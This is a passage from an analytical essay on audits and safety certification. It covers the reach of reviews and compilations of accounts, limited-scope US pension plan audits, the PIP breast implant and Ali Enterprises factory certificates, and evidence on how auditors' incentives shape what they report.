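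The Institute, by then renamed the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), had supported the firm, arguing that the courts should apply the profession's own standards, which required no audit procedures on unaudited accounts. Chesarek points out that the firm had not followed those standards either. They required the word "unaudited" on every page, and Rothenberg had written only "Subject to comments in letter of transmittal".

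After the case, an AICPA task force published a guide recommending written engagement letters, in which the accountant describes the service and states that it is not an audit. In a 1972 survey cited by Chesarek, 11% of responding firms always used such letters and 48% never did. The AICPA did not require a written understanding for reviews and similar work until it issued a 2009 standard, which Accounting Today's *AICPA Issues Compilation and Review Standard* describes.

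Disputes about what an accountant noticed still reach the New York courts. King & Spalding's *Court Allows Claims Against Accounting Firm to Proceed* (2024) reports on an appeal by the majority owners of the Stardust Diner, who accused a minority owner of looting the business. The diner's accounting firm had agreed only to prepare unaudited accounts and tax filings. The majority owners allege that the firm discovered the fraud and didn't tell them, and the court let their claims proceed.

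### Compilation and review

In December 1978 the AICPA issued its first Statement on Standards for Accounting and Review Services (SSARS 1). It applied to companies that do not file accounts with a regulator to sell or trade securities publicly. According to the Journal of Accountancy, an accountant could no longer give such a company unaudited accounts without meeting a minimum standard. WICPA's *Comps, Reviews & Preparations* (2024), a course description from Wisconsin's accounting institute, traces the new services to a 1960s lawsuit over a missed fraud, evidently the 1136 Tenants' case.

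SSARS 1 defined two services, the compilation and the review. In a compilation, the accountant arranges management's figures into accounts, reads them for obvious errors and gives no assurance. An accountant who learns that the figures are wrong or incomplete must ask for better ones, and must withdraw if the client refuses. This duty is close to the second ground of the 1971 decision. A review adds enquiry and analysis, and gives limited assurance.

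Today the IAASB's *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* (2012), or ISRE 2400, governs reviews in many countries. The American equivalent is a section of the AICPA's standards called AR-C 90, which the AICPA has since aligned with the international rules, according to Surgent (2026), a training company for accountants. A review under either standard runs roughly as follows:

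1. **Understand the business.** The practitioner learns how the company earns its money and keeps its books, decides how large an error would be material, and identifies the items most likely to contain one.
2. **Ask management.** The questions cover accounting estimates, dealings with related people and companies, unusual transactions, known or suspected fraud, events since the year-end, and whether the company can stay in business.
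3. **Compare figures with expectations.** The practitioner works out what a figure should be from last year's accounts, a budget, the industry or other figures in the same accounts, and looks for gaps.
4. **Follow up what looks wrong.** As in other limited assurance work, the practitioner must pursue a suspected material misstatement until they settle the matter.
5. **Obtain written representations.** Management confirms in writing that it has accepted responsibility for the accounts and disclosed everything relevant. If it refuses, the practitioner cannot give a normal conclusion.
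6. **Report in the negative form.** ISRE 2400 uses the familiar "nothing has come to our attention". The American version states that the accountant is "not aware of any material modifications" that the accounts need.

The third step provides most of the evidence that does not come directly from management's answers. Suppose a company employs 50 people at an average of $48,000 a year. Its wages should come to about $2.4 million, but the accounts show $2.6 million. The practitioner asks why, and the finance director says a large order required overtime. If sales also rose that quarter, the practitioner may accept the answer. An auditor would normally also inspect the payroll records.

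### What a review leaves out

A review normally omits several procedures that an audit relies on, and most of them would have helped against Riker:

- **Confirmation by outsiders.** The practitioner does not write to banks, lenders or customers. A letter to the mortgage lender or the city's tax office would have revealed the overdue payments.
- **Physical inspection and source documents.** The practitioner does not count stock, or trace entries to invoices and cancelled cheques. Riker could not have produced genuine cheques for bills he never paid.
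- **Tests of controls.** The practitioner does not test whether the company's safeguards against error and theft work. At the cooperative, the same agent held the money, paid the bills and reported on the payments.

The standards do not forbid any of these procedures, and a practitioner who is following up a suspicion may need them.

The comparisons in step three would probably not have caught Riker. The taxes and mortgage interest he falsely claimed to have paid were real obligations, so their amounts could look normal. Questions and requests for written representations would have gone mainly to Riker himself. The missing invoices would have offered the best chance of catching him, because today's standards would require a reviewer who found $44,000 of them to follow up.

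### Evidence on reviews and audits

One way to judge enquiry and analysis is to measure how often they first alert auditors to the errors found in full audits. Hylas and Ashton (1982), in *Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, studied 281 errors from 152 audits. Analysis of the figures gave the first sign of about 27% of them. Including discussions with the client and expectations from earlier years brought the share to nearly half.

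This is a good result for methods that take so little work, but it probably overstates how well a review would do. The sample contains only errors that somebody found, so it leaves out any that the whole audit missed. The auditors could also follow up each sign of error with detailed tests, while a reviewer may accept a plausible explanation. And a careful forger produces figures that show no sign of error, as Coster did at McKesson & Robbins.

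Many private American companies have no legal duty to buy an audit, so researchers can also measure an audit's value to lenders by comparing the interest rates of companies that buy one with those of companies that don't. *The Value of Auditor Assurance* (Blackwell, Noland and Winters, 1998) examined 212 revolving credit agreements with small private firms and found that audited borrowers paid about 0.25 percentage points less. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) used a much larger private database and found a difference of 0.69 points. On a $2 million loan, those savings come to $5,000 and $13,800 a year.

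Minnis also found a likely reason. Accounts contain many estimates of money the company has earned or owes but not yet received or paid, and these estimates predicted later cash flows better in audited accounts than in unaudited ones. Lenders also gave audited figures more weight when setting interest rates.

*The Demand for Financial Statements in an Unregulated Environment* (Allee and Yohn, 2009) used a national survey of small businesses and linked audits to easier access to credit, but not to lower borrowing costs.

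The main figures in these studies compare audited companies with unaudited ones, so they do not measure how much of the benefit a review would provide. They are also open to selection bias, because a well-run company may be both a safer borrower and more willing to pay for an audit.

Lennox and Pittman (2011) studied that second effect in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*. After Britain stopped requiring audits of many small companies, some kept buying them. These companies were audited both before and after the change, yet their credit ratings tended to rise once the audit was voluntary. Lenders therefore seem to value a company's willingness to be audited as well as the audit itself. A company that chooses a review may lose some of that benefit even if its accounts are just as accurate.

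### Subjects without stable figures

Comparison works well on accounts because the figures constrain one another. Sales affect cash and the amount customers owe, wages depend on the number of staff, and most businesses are similar from one year to the next. A false figure will therefore often be inconsistent with another figure.

The method becomes much weaker as figures become harder to predict. Suppose honest wage figures are normally distributed around the practitioner's estimate with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the practitioner investigates any gap above $100,000. About 5% of honest figures will cause a false alarm, and the practitioner will catch a $200,000 overstatement about 98% of the time. Now suppose the standard deviation is $200,000. To keep false alarms at 5%, the practitioner must raise the threshold to $400,000, and will then catch the same overstatement only 16% of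 the time.

Safety records often have this weakness or a worse one. If a chemical plant reports three leaks this year after twelve last year, it may have become safer, or its staff may have stopped reporting leaks. No other figure has to balance against the leak count. An AI developer that replaces its main model every few months may not have a comparable earlier period. If its filters block 40% fewer dangerous requests than in the previous quarter, users may have made fewer such requests, the new model may sort them differently, or the filters may have become worse.

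Many safety questions involve no figures. A practitioner cannot, for example, calculate how often managers should have overruled their engineers and compare the result with a ledger. Without such comparisons, a review consists mostly of asking management questions and collecting its signed answers. To reach a level of assurance similar to that of a review of accounts, the practitioner has to use procedures that such a review normally omits, such as reading the engineers' original messages, speaking to staff without their managers present, and testing the safeguards directly.

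## Limited-scope audits of US pension plans

American pension law created what accountants called a limited-scope audit. The auditor tests part of a plan's accounts at full depth and does not test the rest, which often includes nearly all the money. A review, by contrast, covers all of a company's accounts lightly. For decades, auditors usually gave no opinion after a limited-scope audit.

### The exemption

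In December 1963 the car maker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, and could not fully pay the pensions it owed to some 4,000 employees. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) traces the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, to that failure. Under ERISA, almost every benefit plan with more than 100 participants must have an independent accountant audit its accounts each year and file the result with the government. The plan's managers choose the auditor on the participants' behalf.

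The act also lets the managers exclude most of the investments from the audit. In the text published by govinfo, the auditor's opinion "need not be expressed" on statements that a bank, similar institution or insurer has prepared and certified as accurate, if a state or federal agency supervises and periodically examines that institution. The U.S. Department of Labor regulation *Limitation on scope of accountant's examination* also exempts the auditor from examining the certified information.

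Suppose a furniture maker's pension plan has 600 members and $60 million. A bank holds $57 million of this in shares and funds, and certifies its statement. If the managers use the exemption, the auditor's work looks roughly like this:

| Item in the accounts | Amount | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Investments at the bank | $57 million | Obtains the certificate, checks that it is valid and compares it with the accounts |
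| Income on those investments | $4 million | The same |
| A share in a warehouse, which the plan owns directly | $2 million | Tests whether it exists, who owns it and what it is worth |
| Contributions the employer still owes | $1 million | Recalculates them from payroll and the plan's rules |
| Contributions received during the year | $5 million | The same, and checks that employees' money arrived on time |
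| Benefits paid during the year | $3 million | Recalculates them and checks that the recipients were eligible |

The auditor tests $3 million of the assets, or 5%. The auditor must also check the members' individual accounts, the plan's expenses and any dealings with people connected to the employer. If the payroll office wrongly left overtime out of the pay on which it calculates contributions, the auditor should find this. But the auditor has no duty to check the value of a fund that the bank's statement lists at $10 million, even if it is really worth $6 million.

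### From a disclaimer to a two-part opinion

When 95% of a plan's assets were untested, the auditor disclaimed an opinion on the accounts as a whole because the possible errors were pervasive. A disclaimer rules out a clean opinion on any part of the accounts, so members got no assurance even on the contributions and benefits that the auditor had tested.

Clark (1998) told Congress in *Employee Benefits*, his testimony for the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that about 34,000 plans received disclaimers of this kind in 1994. He said that a disclaimer gave members no basis for judging whether the excluded investments were open to fraud or mismanagement. He also thought the wording was confusing, because the auditor gave no opinion on the accounts but then gave some assurance that their form and content complied with the Labor Department's rules.

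Use of the exemption still grew. Figures quoted in BenefitsLink's *$3 Trillion at Risk Due to Availability of Limited Scope Audits* (2012) put the assets excluded from plan audits at $520 billion in 1989, or 43% of the total, and $3.3 trillion in 2010, or 58%. Limited-scope audits rose from 48% of all plan audits in 2001 to 83% in 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015). The share was still 83% in 2020.

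In July 2019 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards 136, which auditors had to apply from plan year 2021. It replaced the usual disclaimer with an opinion in two parts:

1. The figures and disclosures that do not come from the certified information are fairly presented in all material respects.
2. The certified information in the accounts agrees with, or derives from, what the institution certified.

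The engagement also got a new name, the ERISA section 103(a)(3)(C) audit. The managers must determine that the institution and its certificate qualify, and the auditor must ask how they made that determination.

For the furniture maker's plan, the auditor now takes responsibility for the $3 million of tested assets and for the year's contributions and benefits. This helps members because errors in those items can directly reduce a pension. In the second part of the opinion, which covers the other $57 million, the auditor confirms only that the managers copied the bank's figures correctly, so members know no more than before about whether those investments exist or what they are worth.

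The form of the report, however, is much more reassuring than before. Each plan states in its annual filing what type of opinion it received, and the accounting firm Belfint has tabulated the usual entries before and after the change. A limited-scope audit used to be listed as a disclaimer. Its successor is listed as an unmodified opinion, like a full audit, and only a second entry shows that the auditor did not examine the certified investments. A member who reads only the first entry could conclude that the auditor had checked everything.

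The new standard might also make auditors more careful, because they can no longer "hide behind the disclaimer", as the U.S. Department of Labor put it. The Department chose plan year 2020 for its latest study as a baseline from before the change. That study was still the most recent in June 2026, when Hunt (2026) described it in *Improving Oversight*, so the standard's effect on audit quality remains unmeasured.

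### What inspectors found in the auditors' files

The Labor Department regularly draws a random sample of plan audits and reads the auditors' working papers. Its inspectors examined 400 of the 81,162 audits for plan year 2011 for the 2015 study, and 307 of the 86,863 audits for plan year 2020 for the 2023 study. They rated each part of an audit against the AICPA's guide. An audit had a major deficiency if the work in at least one part fell so far short that it damaged the quality of the whole audit.

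The Department estimates that 39% of all plan audits had a major deficiency in the 2015 study and 30% in the 2023 study. Earlier studies found 23% in 1989, 19% in 1997 and 33% in 2004. The failures had much to do with how often an accounting firm did this kind of work:

| Plan audits the firm performs in a year | 2015 study, all audits | 2023 study, all audits | 2023 study, full scope | 2023 study, limited scope |
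|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 76% | 70% | 70% of 10 | 70% of 10 |
| 3–5 | 68% | 51% | 75% of 8 | 50% of 14 |
| 6–24 | 67% | 50% | 25% of 8 | 52% of 46 |
| 25–99 | 42% | 38% | 31% of 13 | 39% of 61 |
| 100 or more | 12% | 17% | 8% of 13 | 19% of 124 |
| Total | 39% | 30% | 38% of 52 | 33% of 255 |

(The totals for all audits are estimates for the whole country. The last two columns are plain counts from the sample.)

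If each row is weighted by its share of all plan audits, about 31% of limited-scope audits would have a major deficiency, against about 20% of full-scope audits. The unweighted figures in the bottom row slightly favor limited-scope audits because 35% of the full-scope audits in the sample came from firms that did five or fewer a year, against 9% of the limited-scope ones, and those firms did both kinds of audit poorly. With only 52 full-scope audits in the sample, chance could still explain the weighted gap.

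The reversal is more striking because full-scope auditors had more opportunities to fail. Inspectors found major deficiencies in the investment work of about a fifth of full-scope audits but only 2% of limited-scope audits, which required little such work. The most common failures across the sample were in the audit work on members' data and contributions, which both kinds of audit must test.

The U.S. Department of Labor had long suspected that auditors take less care when they know they will give no opinion, but its 2015 evidence for this was weak. It reported that almost 60% of the limited-scope audits in its sample had major deficiencies outside investments. However, it had deliberately sampled many small firms, and 234 of all 400 audits (59%) had a major deficiency in at least one area. The Department also noted that deficiencies had risen along with the use of limited-scope audits.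 In the next study, limited-scope audits were just as common, but the deficiency rate was nine percentage points lower.

### Whether to keep the exemption

Supporters of the exemption argue that somebody else already checks the bank that holds a plan's assets. Bradford Campbell, a lawyer who once ran the Labor Department's benefits agency, told PLANADVISER, a trade publication, that "multiple, duplicative audits" of such assets would be "expensive, impractical and wasteful". Without the exemption, if a bank held investments for 2,000 plans, 2,000 audit teams would test many of the same records, and the plans' members could end up paying for it.

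This argument was strong in 1974. *Limited-Scope Audits Provide Inadequate Protections to Retirement Plan Participants* (2014), a report by the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General, describes the original arrangement. Plans then mostly owned government securities and publicly traded stocks and bonds, and the bank kept the paper certificates in its vault. The bank's auditors could count the certificates, its regulator could check the vault's safeguards, and anyone could look up the price of a share.

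By 2014 many plans also owned stakes in hedge funds, private equity and other assets without a market price. The Inspector General sampled 44 plans that held such assets and used the exemption. In 82% of them, the bank or other custodian only kept records. It recorded values supplied by others, often the investment fund itself, and certified that its books were complete and accurate, but not that the assets existed or were worth the stated amount. Only 9% of the plans had a robust process of their own for verifying and valuing their assets.

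These figures do not describe every plan that uses the exemption. If a plan holds only widely traded funds with published daily prices, the 1974 assumptions about value are still largely correct. But plans hold large sums in other kinds of investment. The Inspector General counted about $1.1 trillion in pooled arrangements that did not themselves need an annual audit.

Congress has kept the limited-scope audit exemption despite repeated recommendations to repeal it. The Inspector General has recommended repeal since 1984, and GAO did so in 1990. The Labor Department agreed, arguing in 2015 that an auditor who must sign a full opinion has a powerful incentive to do the work properly. It also suggested that Congress could instead let the Secretary of Labor decide when a limited-scope audit is an acceptable substitute for a full one. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA also recommended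 that the Department seek repeal, though its members would presumably earn more from full audits.

Giving the Secretary the power to choose seems to me the better proposal. Repeal would make auditors retest index funds, where the risk is small. Current law exempts a hedge fund on the same terms as an index fund if a qualifying bank certifies its value.

### When a certificate is good evidence

Suppose the $10 million fund in the furniture maker's plan is a private equity fund whose true value is $6 million. The fund's manager reports $10 million to the bank. The bank records the figure and certifies its records, the plan's managers copy it into their accounts, and the auditor confirms that the accounts match the certificate. The bank and the auditor have each made a true statement, but the accounts overstate the plan's assets by $4 million, or about 7%. All of the documents depend on one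 estimate by the fund's manager, whose fees may rise with the fund's value. Price Waterhouse's many papers on McKesson's drugs also depended on one source, in that case a forger.

A certificate can therefore replace the auditor's own test only if the certifier has checked the fact that the reader needs, using at least some evidence that does not come from an interested party. Somebody must also check the certifier's work on that fact. A regulator may thoroughly examine a bank's ability to repay its depositors without checking the value of a client's private equity fund. The Inspector General found that the public knew little about what these custodians' regulators examined.

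The auditor also has to read the certificate. In 2015 the Labor Department's inspectors found ten limited-scope audits with no certificate in the file, five in which the certifying institution did not qualify, and three in which the certificate was unsigned. One auditor had obtained the certificate 17 months after signing the audit report. Computerwoche's *Improving the Auditing of Employee Benefit Plans* describes an official advisory council's proposal that plans attach the certificate to their annual filing, which would let outsiders catch such errors.

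Plan managers face a similar problem when they choose an auditor. Accounting firms must regularly undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their quality controls and a sample of their work. In the 2023 study, firms that had passed peer review performed 91% of the audits with major deficiencies and 99% of the audits without any. A pass therefore gave managers almost no help in telling good pension auditors from bad ones. The AICPA argues that peer review assesses a whole firm, and that poor work on one pension plan may not justify a lower grade. That may be fair to the firm, but managers need separate evidence about the quality of its pension audits.

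A single auditor can already examine the controls of a bank or record-keeper in depth and issue a SOC 1 report for the auditors of all its clients to use. This is cheaper than having every plan's auditor examine the bank, and it avoids much of the duplication that Campbell objects to. But each plan's auditor must still read the report, check that it covers the right period, and test the controls that it leaves to the employer. In the 2015 study, inspectors found 37 audits with no evidence that the auditor had done anything with such a report. Even a good SOC 1 report would show only that the bank reliably records the figures it receives. Someone independent of the private equity fund's manager would still have to work out what the fund is worth.

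## Safety certificates before the PIP implant scandal and the Ali Enterprises fire

People rely on safety certificates for medical devices and factories much as a pension auditor relies on a bank's certificate, but a mistake can injure or kill people rather than put savings at risk. In the 2000s a German certifier approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In August 2012 an Italian certifier approved the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, where more than 250 people died in a fire a few weeks later.

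### What TÜV Rheinland approved

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in the south of France and sold them around the world. A manufacturer that sells medical devices in the European Union must put the CE mark on them to declare that they meet EU requirements. For riskier devices, it first needs the approval of a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check manufacturers. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group.

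TÜV audited PIP's quality system, the company's procedures for designing, making and inspecting its implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design dossier, which named a gel from the American supplier Nusil.

The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, set out the dates in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It certified the implant design in March 2004 and again in May 2009. PIP had started using an unapproved gel in October 2002, so when TÜV first certified the design, the company had already been departing from it for 17 months.

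According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and during that period never inspected the company's business records or had the implants inspected. French courts, which could draw on a criminal investigation, found, however, that the auditors had checked the purchasing department.

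### How PIP hid the gel

PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they learned that an audit was coming. The company also deleted records of buying that gel from its purchasing database, but did not add false purchases of Nusil, the approved gel, in their place. The records therefore showed Nusil purchases falling sharply from 2002 and stopping in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 implants of the certified type. At 300 grams each, those implants would have needed about six tonnes of gel.

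Searching the database for suspicious materials would have turned up nothing, but an auditor who tried to trace the gel in the finished implants would have found that much of it was unaccounted for. The auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill could have caught its manager in the 1890s with much the same arithmetic.

| Check | What it could have shown | What could have defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare gel purchases with implants made | About 20,000 implants and no approved gel bought in 2004 | Invented purchases, or a large stock from earlier years |
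| Ask Nusil how much it had delivered | The same gap, from a source outside PIP | A supplier that helped to deceive the auditor |
| Arrive without notice | The unapproved gel in the factory | A warning, or a long wait at the gate |
| Test implants already in hospitals | The wrong gel inside them | A test that could not tell the gels apart |

Small samples would have been enough for product tests. If half the implants in circulation had contained the wrong gel, a random sample of five would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. PIP also could not have chosen which implants an auditor took from hospitals.

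Inspectors from the French health products agency discovered the substitution on 16 and 17 March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants might rupture early. DW's *PIP breast implants* cites a 2012 British report that found that PIP implants ruptured at twice the rate of others. In 2016 an appeal court convicted PIP's managers of fraud, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received four years in prison.

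### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's work did not exist to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough if nothing gave cause for suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's court what the medical devices directive required.

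In February 2017, the Court of Justice ruled that the directive obliged a notified body to inspect the manufacturer's premises and to return periodically. The directive also allowed surprise visits, product tests and demands for further information, but it imposed no general duty to use any of them.

The Court rejected the argument by TÜV and others that these powers were entirely optional. A notified body had to withdraw or restrict a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements, and this duty would mean nothing if the body could ignore signs of noncompliance. Once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. Accountants have a similar duty in limited assurance work.

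The Court also held that notified bodies take part in certification to protect the people who use the devices. Under the ruling, national law determines when an injured patient can claim compensation from a notified body.

Under this approach, a certifier that never opens the purchase records will not see that the gel is missing, and so may never have a duty to look for it. *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*, in the trade publication Medtech Insight, reported that the judgment left manufacturers and certifiers unsure whether surprise audits were still necessary.

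### The French and German judgments

Schmitt lost her case when it returned to Germany's Bundesgerichtshof in June 2017. In its *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020), however, the court held that patients can in principle sue a notified body for negligence, because the German rules on certification exist partly to protect them. They cannot sue under the body's contract with the manufacturer.

French courts took about ten years to settle whether TÜV was at fault. The commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, in a case brought by distributors and about 1,700 women. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015, finding that TÜV had met its obligations. The Cour de cassation quashed the appeal court's ruling in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

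The Toulon commercial court had meanwhile ruled against TÜV in a second, larger group of claims, and this time the appeal court in Aix agreed. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), checking the purchase records would have revealed the mismatch over several years and should have led to surprise checks. The court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety. It rejected 6,205 others whose documents did not establish that they had the certified model.

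Three months later the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV liable, but only for a limited period. TÜV's lawyer replied that this contradicted both the Schmitt ruling and a January 2021 decision by the Versailles appeal court.

TÜV made several arguments when the Aix decision reached the Cour de cassation:

- Professional standards called for periodic audits and sampling, with deeper checks only if there were signs of trouble.
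- PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, so matching one gel to one product meant separating the orders and allowing for stock and cancellations.
- The reported rupture rate for PIP implants was around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers, and rose only in late 2009.

The second argument would be strong if purchases had fallen 10% short of what production required, but it is much weaker for a year with 20,000 implants and no purchases. The third argument supports TÜV on what it could have learned from complaints, but it also shows why a certifier should not wait for them. The purchase records showed signs of a problem about five years before the rupture figures did.

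In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault. Certifiers had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and the auditors had examined PIP's purchasing department between 2004 and 2009. The gel missing from the records they were already checking was therefore a sign of non-compliance, and it justified a surprise visit. The court accepted that such a visit, or a question to Nusil, would have exposed the substitution.

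French judges could thus find TÜV at fault without imposing the general duty that the Court of Justice had rejected. The Court had worked from a German account in which TÜV never inspected business records. It would be strange if a certifier were legally safer for having looked at less.

The Cour de cassation quashed part of the Aix decision because the appeal court had made TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted the mismatch at their audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. A certifier's negligence cannot have caused sales made before there was anything for it to notice. The court sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon.

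For years the women received only advances on their compensation. On 29 January 2026 the Toulon court ordered the first final payments, of between €6,000 and €47,000, to 371 women, 341 of them British. Their lawyer told the news agency EFE that he expected similar decisions over the next two years (Swissinfo, *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*).

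### What EU law requires now

In September 2013, before the court cases over the PIP scandal had ended, the European Commission responded with a non-binding recommendation that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits at least once every three years.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the old directive in May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory. Under its main procedure for auditing quality systems, the notified body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once a year and an unannounced audit at least once every five years. It must not tell the manufacturer when the unannounced audits are planned. During these audits, it must also test a sample of devices, or of material from the production process, against the approved documents.

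For devices in the highest risk class, the yearly surveillance must include a test of essential parts or materials. Where appropriate, the notified body must also check that the quantities of parts or materials a company made or bought match the number of finished devices.

The quantity check would probably have caught PIP sooner than unannounced audits. PIP used the unapproved gel for almost seven and a half years. If unannounced audits were five years apart, the first could have come as late as October 2007, while a yearly comparison of gel purchased and implants made could have exposed the problem by the end of 2004. The two work best together, since a company that knows about the quantity check may forge its purchase records, and an unannounced audit gives it less time to make the factory match them.

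### The Ali Enterprises certificate

Ali Enterprises made clothes in the Baldia Town district of Karachi, mostly for the German discount chain KiK. Fire broke out there on 11 September 2012. Early counts put the dead at 289, and later ones at about 260.

About three weeks before the fire, the factory received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that Social Accountability International, an American organisation, first published in 1997. The standard covers child labour, pay and working hours as well as health and safety. RINA, a certification company based in Genoa, issued the certificate and relied on a Pakistani firm, Renaissance Inspection and Certification Agency, to inspect the factory. Certifiers arrange a first SA8000 audit with the factory, so managers know when to expect it.

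Investigators found that barred windows and locked exits had trapped workers inside, where many suffocated or burned. They first suspected a short circuit, but a later team concluded that arsonists had set the fire after the owners refused to pay extortion money. In September 2020 a Karachi court sentenced two men to death for the arson.

RINA maintained that the factory had met the standard when the inspectors visited, and later blamed the arson for the disaster. Survivors and campaign groups brought a complaint against RINA in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation produced a draft settlement, which RINA declined to sign in 2020.

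The finding of arson establishes who started the fire, but it does little to justify the certificate, because fire exits have to work however a fire begins. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, reconstructed the fire in a computer simulation in 2018 and concluded that the building's poor fire safety had made the fire far more deadly.

RINA's other defence, that conditions were acceptable on the day, is plausible only for some hazards. A manager can unlock a door for an inspector and lock it again that evening. An announced visit is poor evidence that doors stay unlocked, and the inspector would need to return without warning or speak to workers away from the factory. But a manager could not easily remove window bars or add a staircase just for an inspection. If the barred windows and the shortage of escape routes were already there in August, a competent inspector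 could have seen them even if the factory had months of notice.

The breadth of SA8000 may have made a fire-safety inspection harder. Checking wages, working hours, union rights and the ages of employees takes different skills from calculating how quickly several hundred people can leave a building. A buyer who sees a single certificate cannot tell how much time the inspectors spent on each subject, or whether any of them understood fire safety.

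### Notice, training and payment

The PIP and Ali Enterprises failures became famous because so many people were hurt. These two cases can't show how often certificates are wrong, or which changes would make inspectors report more of the problems present. Research that compares many inspections can provide more evidence on both questions.

The evidence that advance notice weakens inspections is thinner than the PIP case might suggest. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish hospitals to inspections with or without warning and found no significant difference in how well they met the required standards. With so few hospitals, the trial could have missed a modest effect. Hospitals also have less reason than PIP to hide things, and many of their faults, such as weak procedures for handling medicines, would take more than a few weeks to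 correct. Unannounced inspections should matter most when a company is hiding something it can quickly move or change.

Auditors' training and who pays them appear to affect factory inspections. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Short and Toffel, 2016) describes an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers to global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had less training or experience, if they had audited the same factory before, or if the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. All-male teams also reported fewer violations than teams that included women.

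These auditors were not assigned at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also counts only the violations that auditors reported, and the actual number is unknown. A returning auditor might report fewer problems because of a friendship with the manager, or because the factory had fixed what the auditor found last time.

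An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided both problems. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit to yearly pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the arrangement:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
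2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent independent staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors reported at most about one violator in eight. Many of their false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

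Plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the rest, and the worst polluters made the biggest reductions. Because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, they could not tell how much of the improvement came from no longer having plants pay their auditors. An auditor paid a fixed fee centrally might still guess the readings if nobody repeated them.

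## The privacy assessments of Facebook under its 2012 settlement

In 2013 Facebook received a clean opinion on its privacy controls, measured against criteria it had put together itself, whereas the certifiers of PIP and Ali Enterprises had worked to standards that others had written. Facebook received another clean opinion in 2017, for a period in which its executives learned that a political consulting firm had improperly obtained users' data.

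### The order of 2012

In 2011 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy. Part of the complaint, reprinted in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, concerns apps, the games and other programs that outside developers ran on Facebook. Users could restrict their profiles to "Only Friends", but if one of those friends installed an app, the app's developer could still read much of the profile, including photos, marital status and employer. A birthday reminder could collect the birthdays of people who had never seen the app. Users could block this on another page, but Facebook described that page as covering the apps "you use", so people who used no apps had no reason to open it.

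Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law. Under the order, which took effect in August 2012, it had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. For 20 years, an outside professional had to assess the programme, first after 180 days and then every two years. Facebook chose the assessor, but an FTC official could reject its choice. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC, but later ones only if the FTC asked for them.

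The FTC also required each assessor to certify that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. It made no provision for a qualified or adverse opinion.

FTC officials expected a great deal from these assessments. In letters to members of the public, the FTC (2012) called them "biennial privacy audits". Megan Gray, a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society who had worked at the FTC, collected other statements from the time in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure that companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". Jim Kohm, an enforcement official, said the agency did not want a rubber stamp and that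 an audit might take six months.

### What PwC examined

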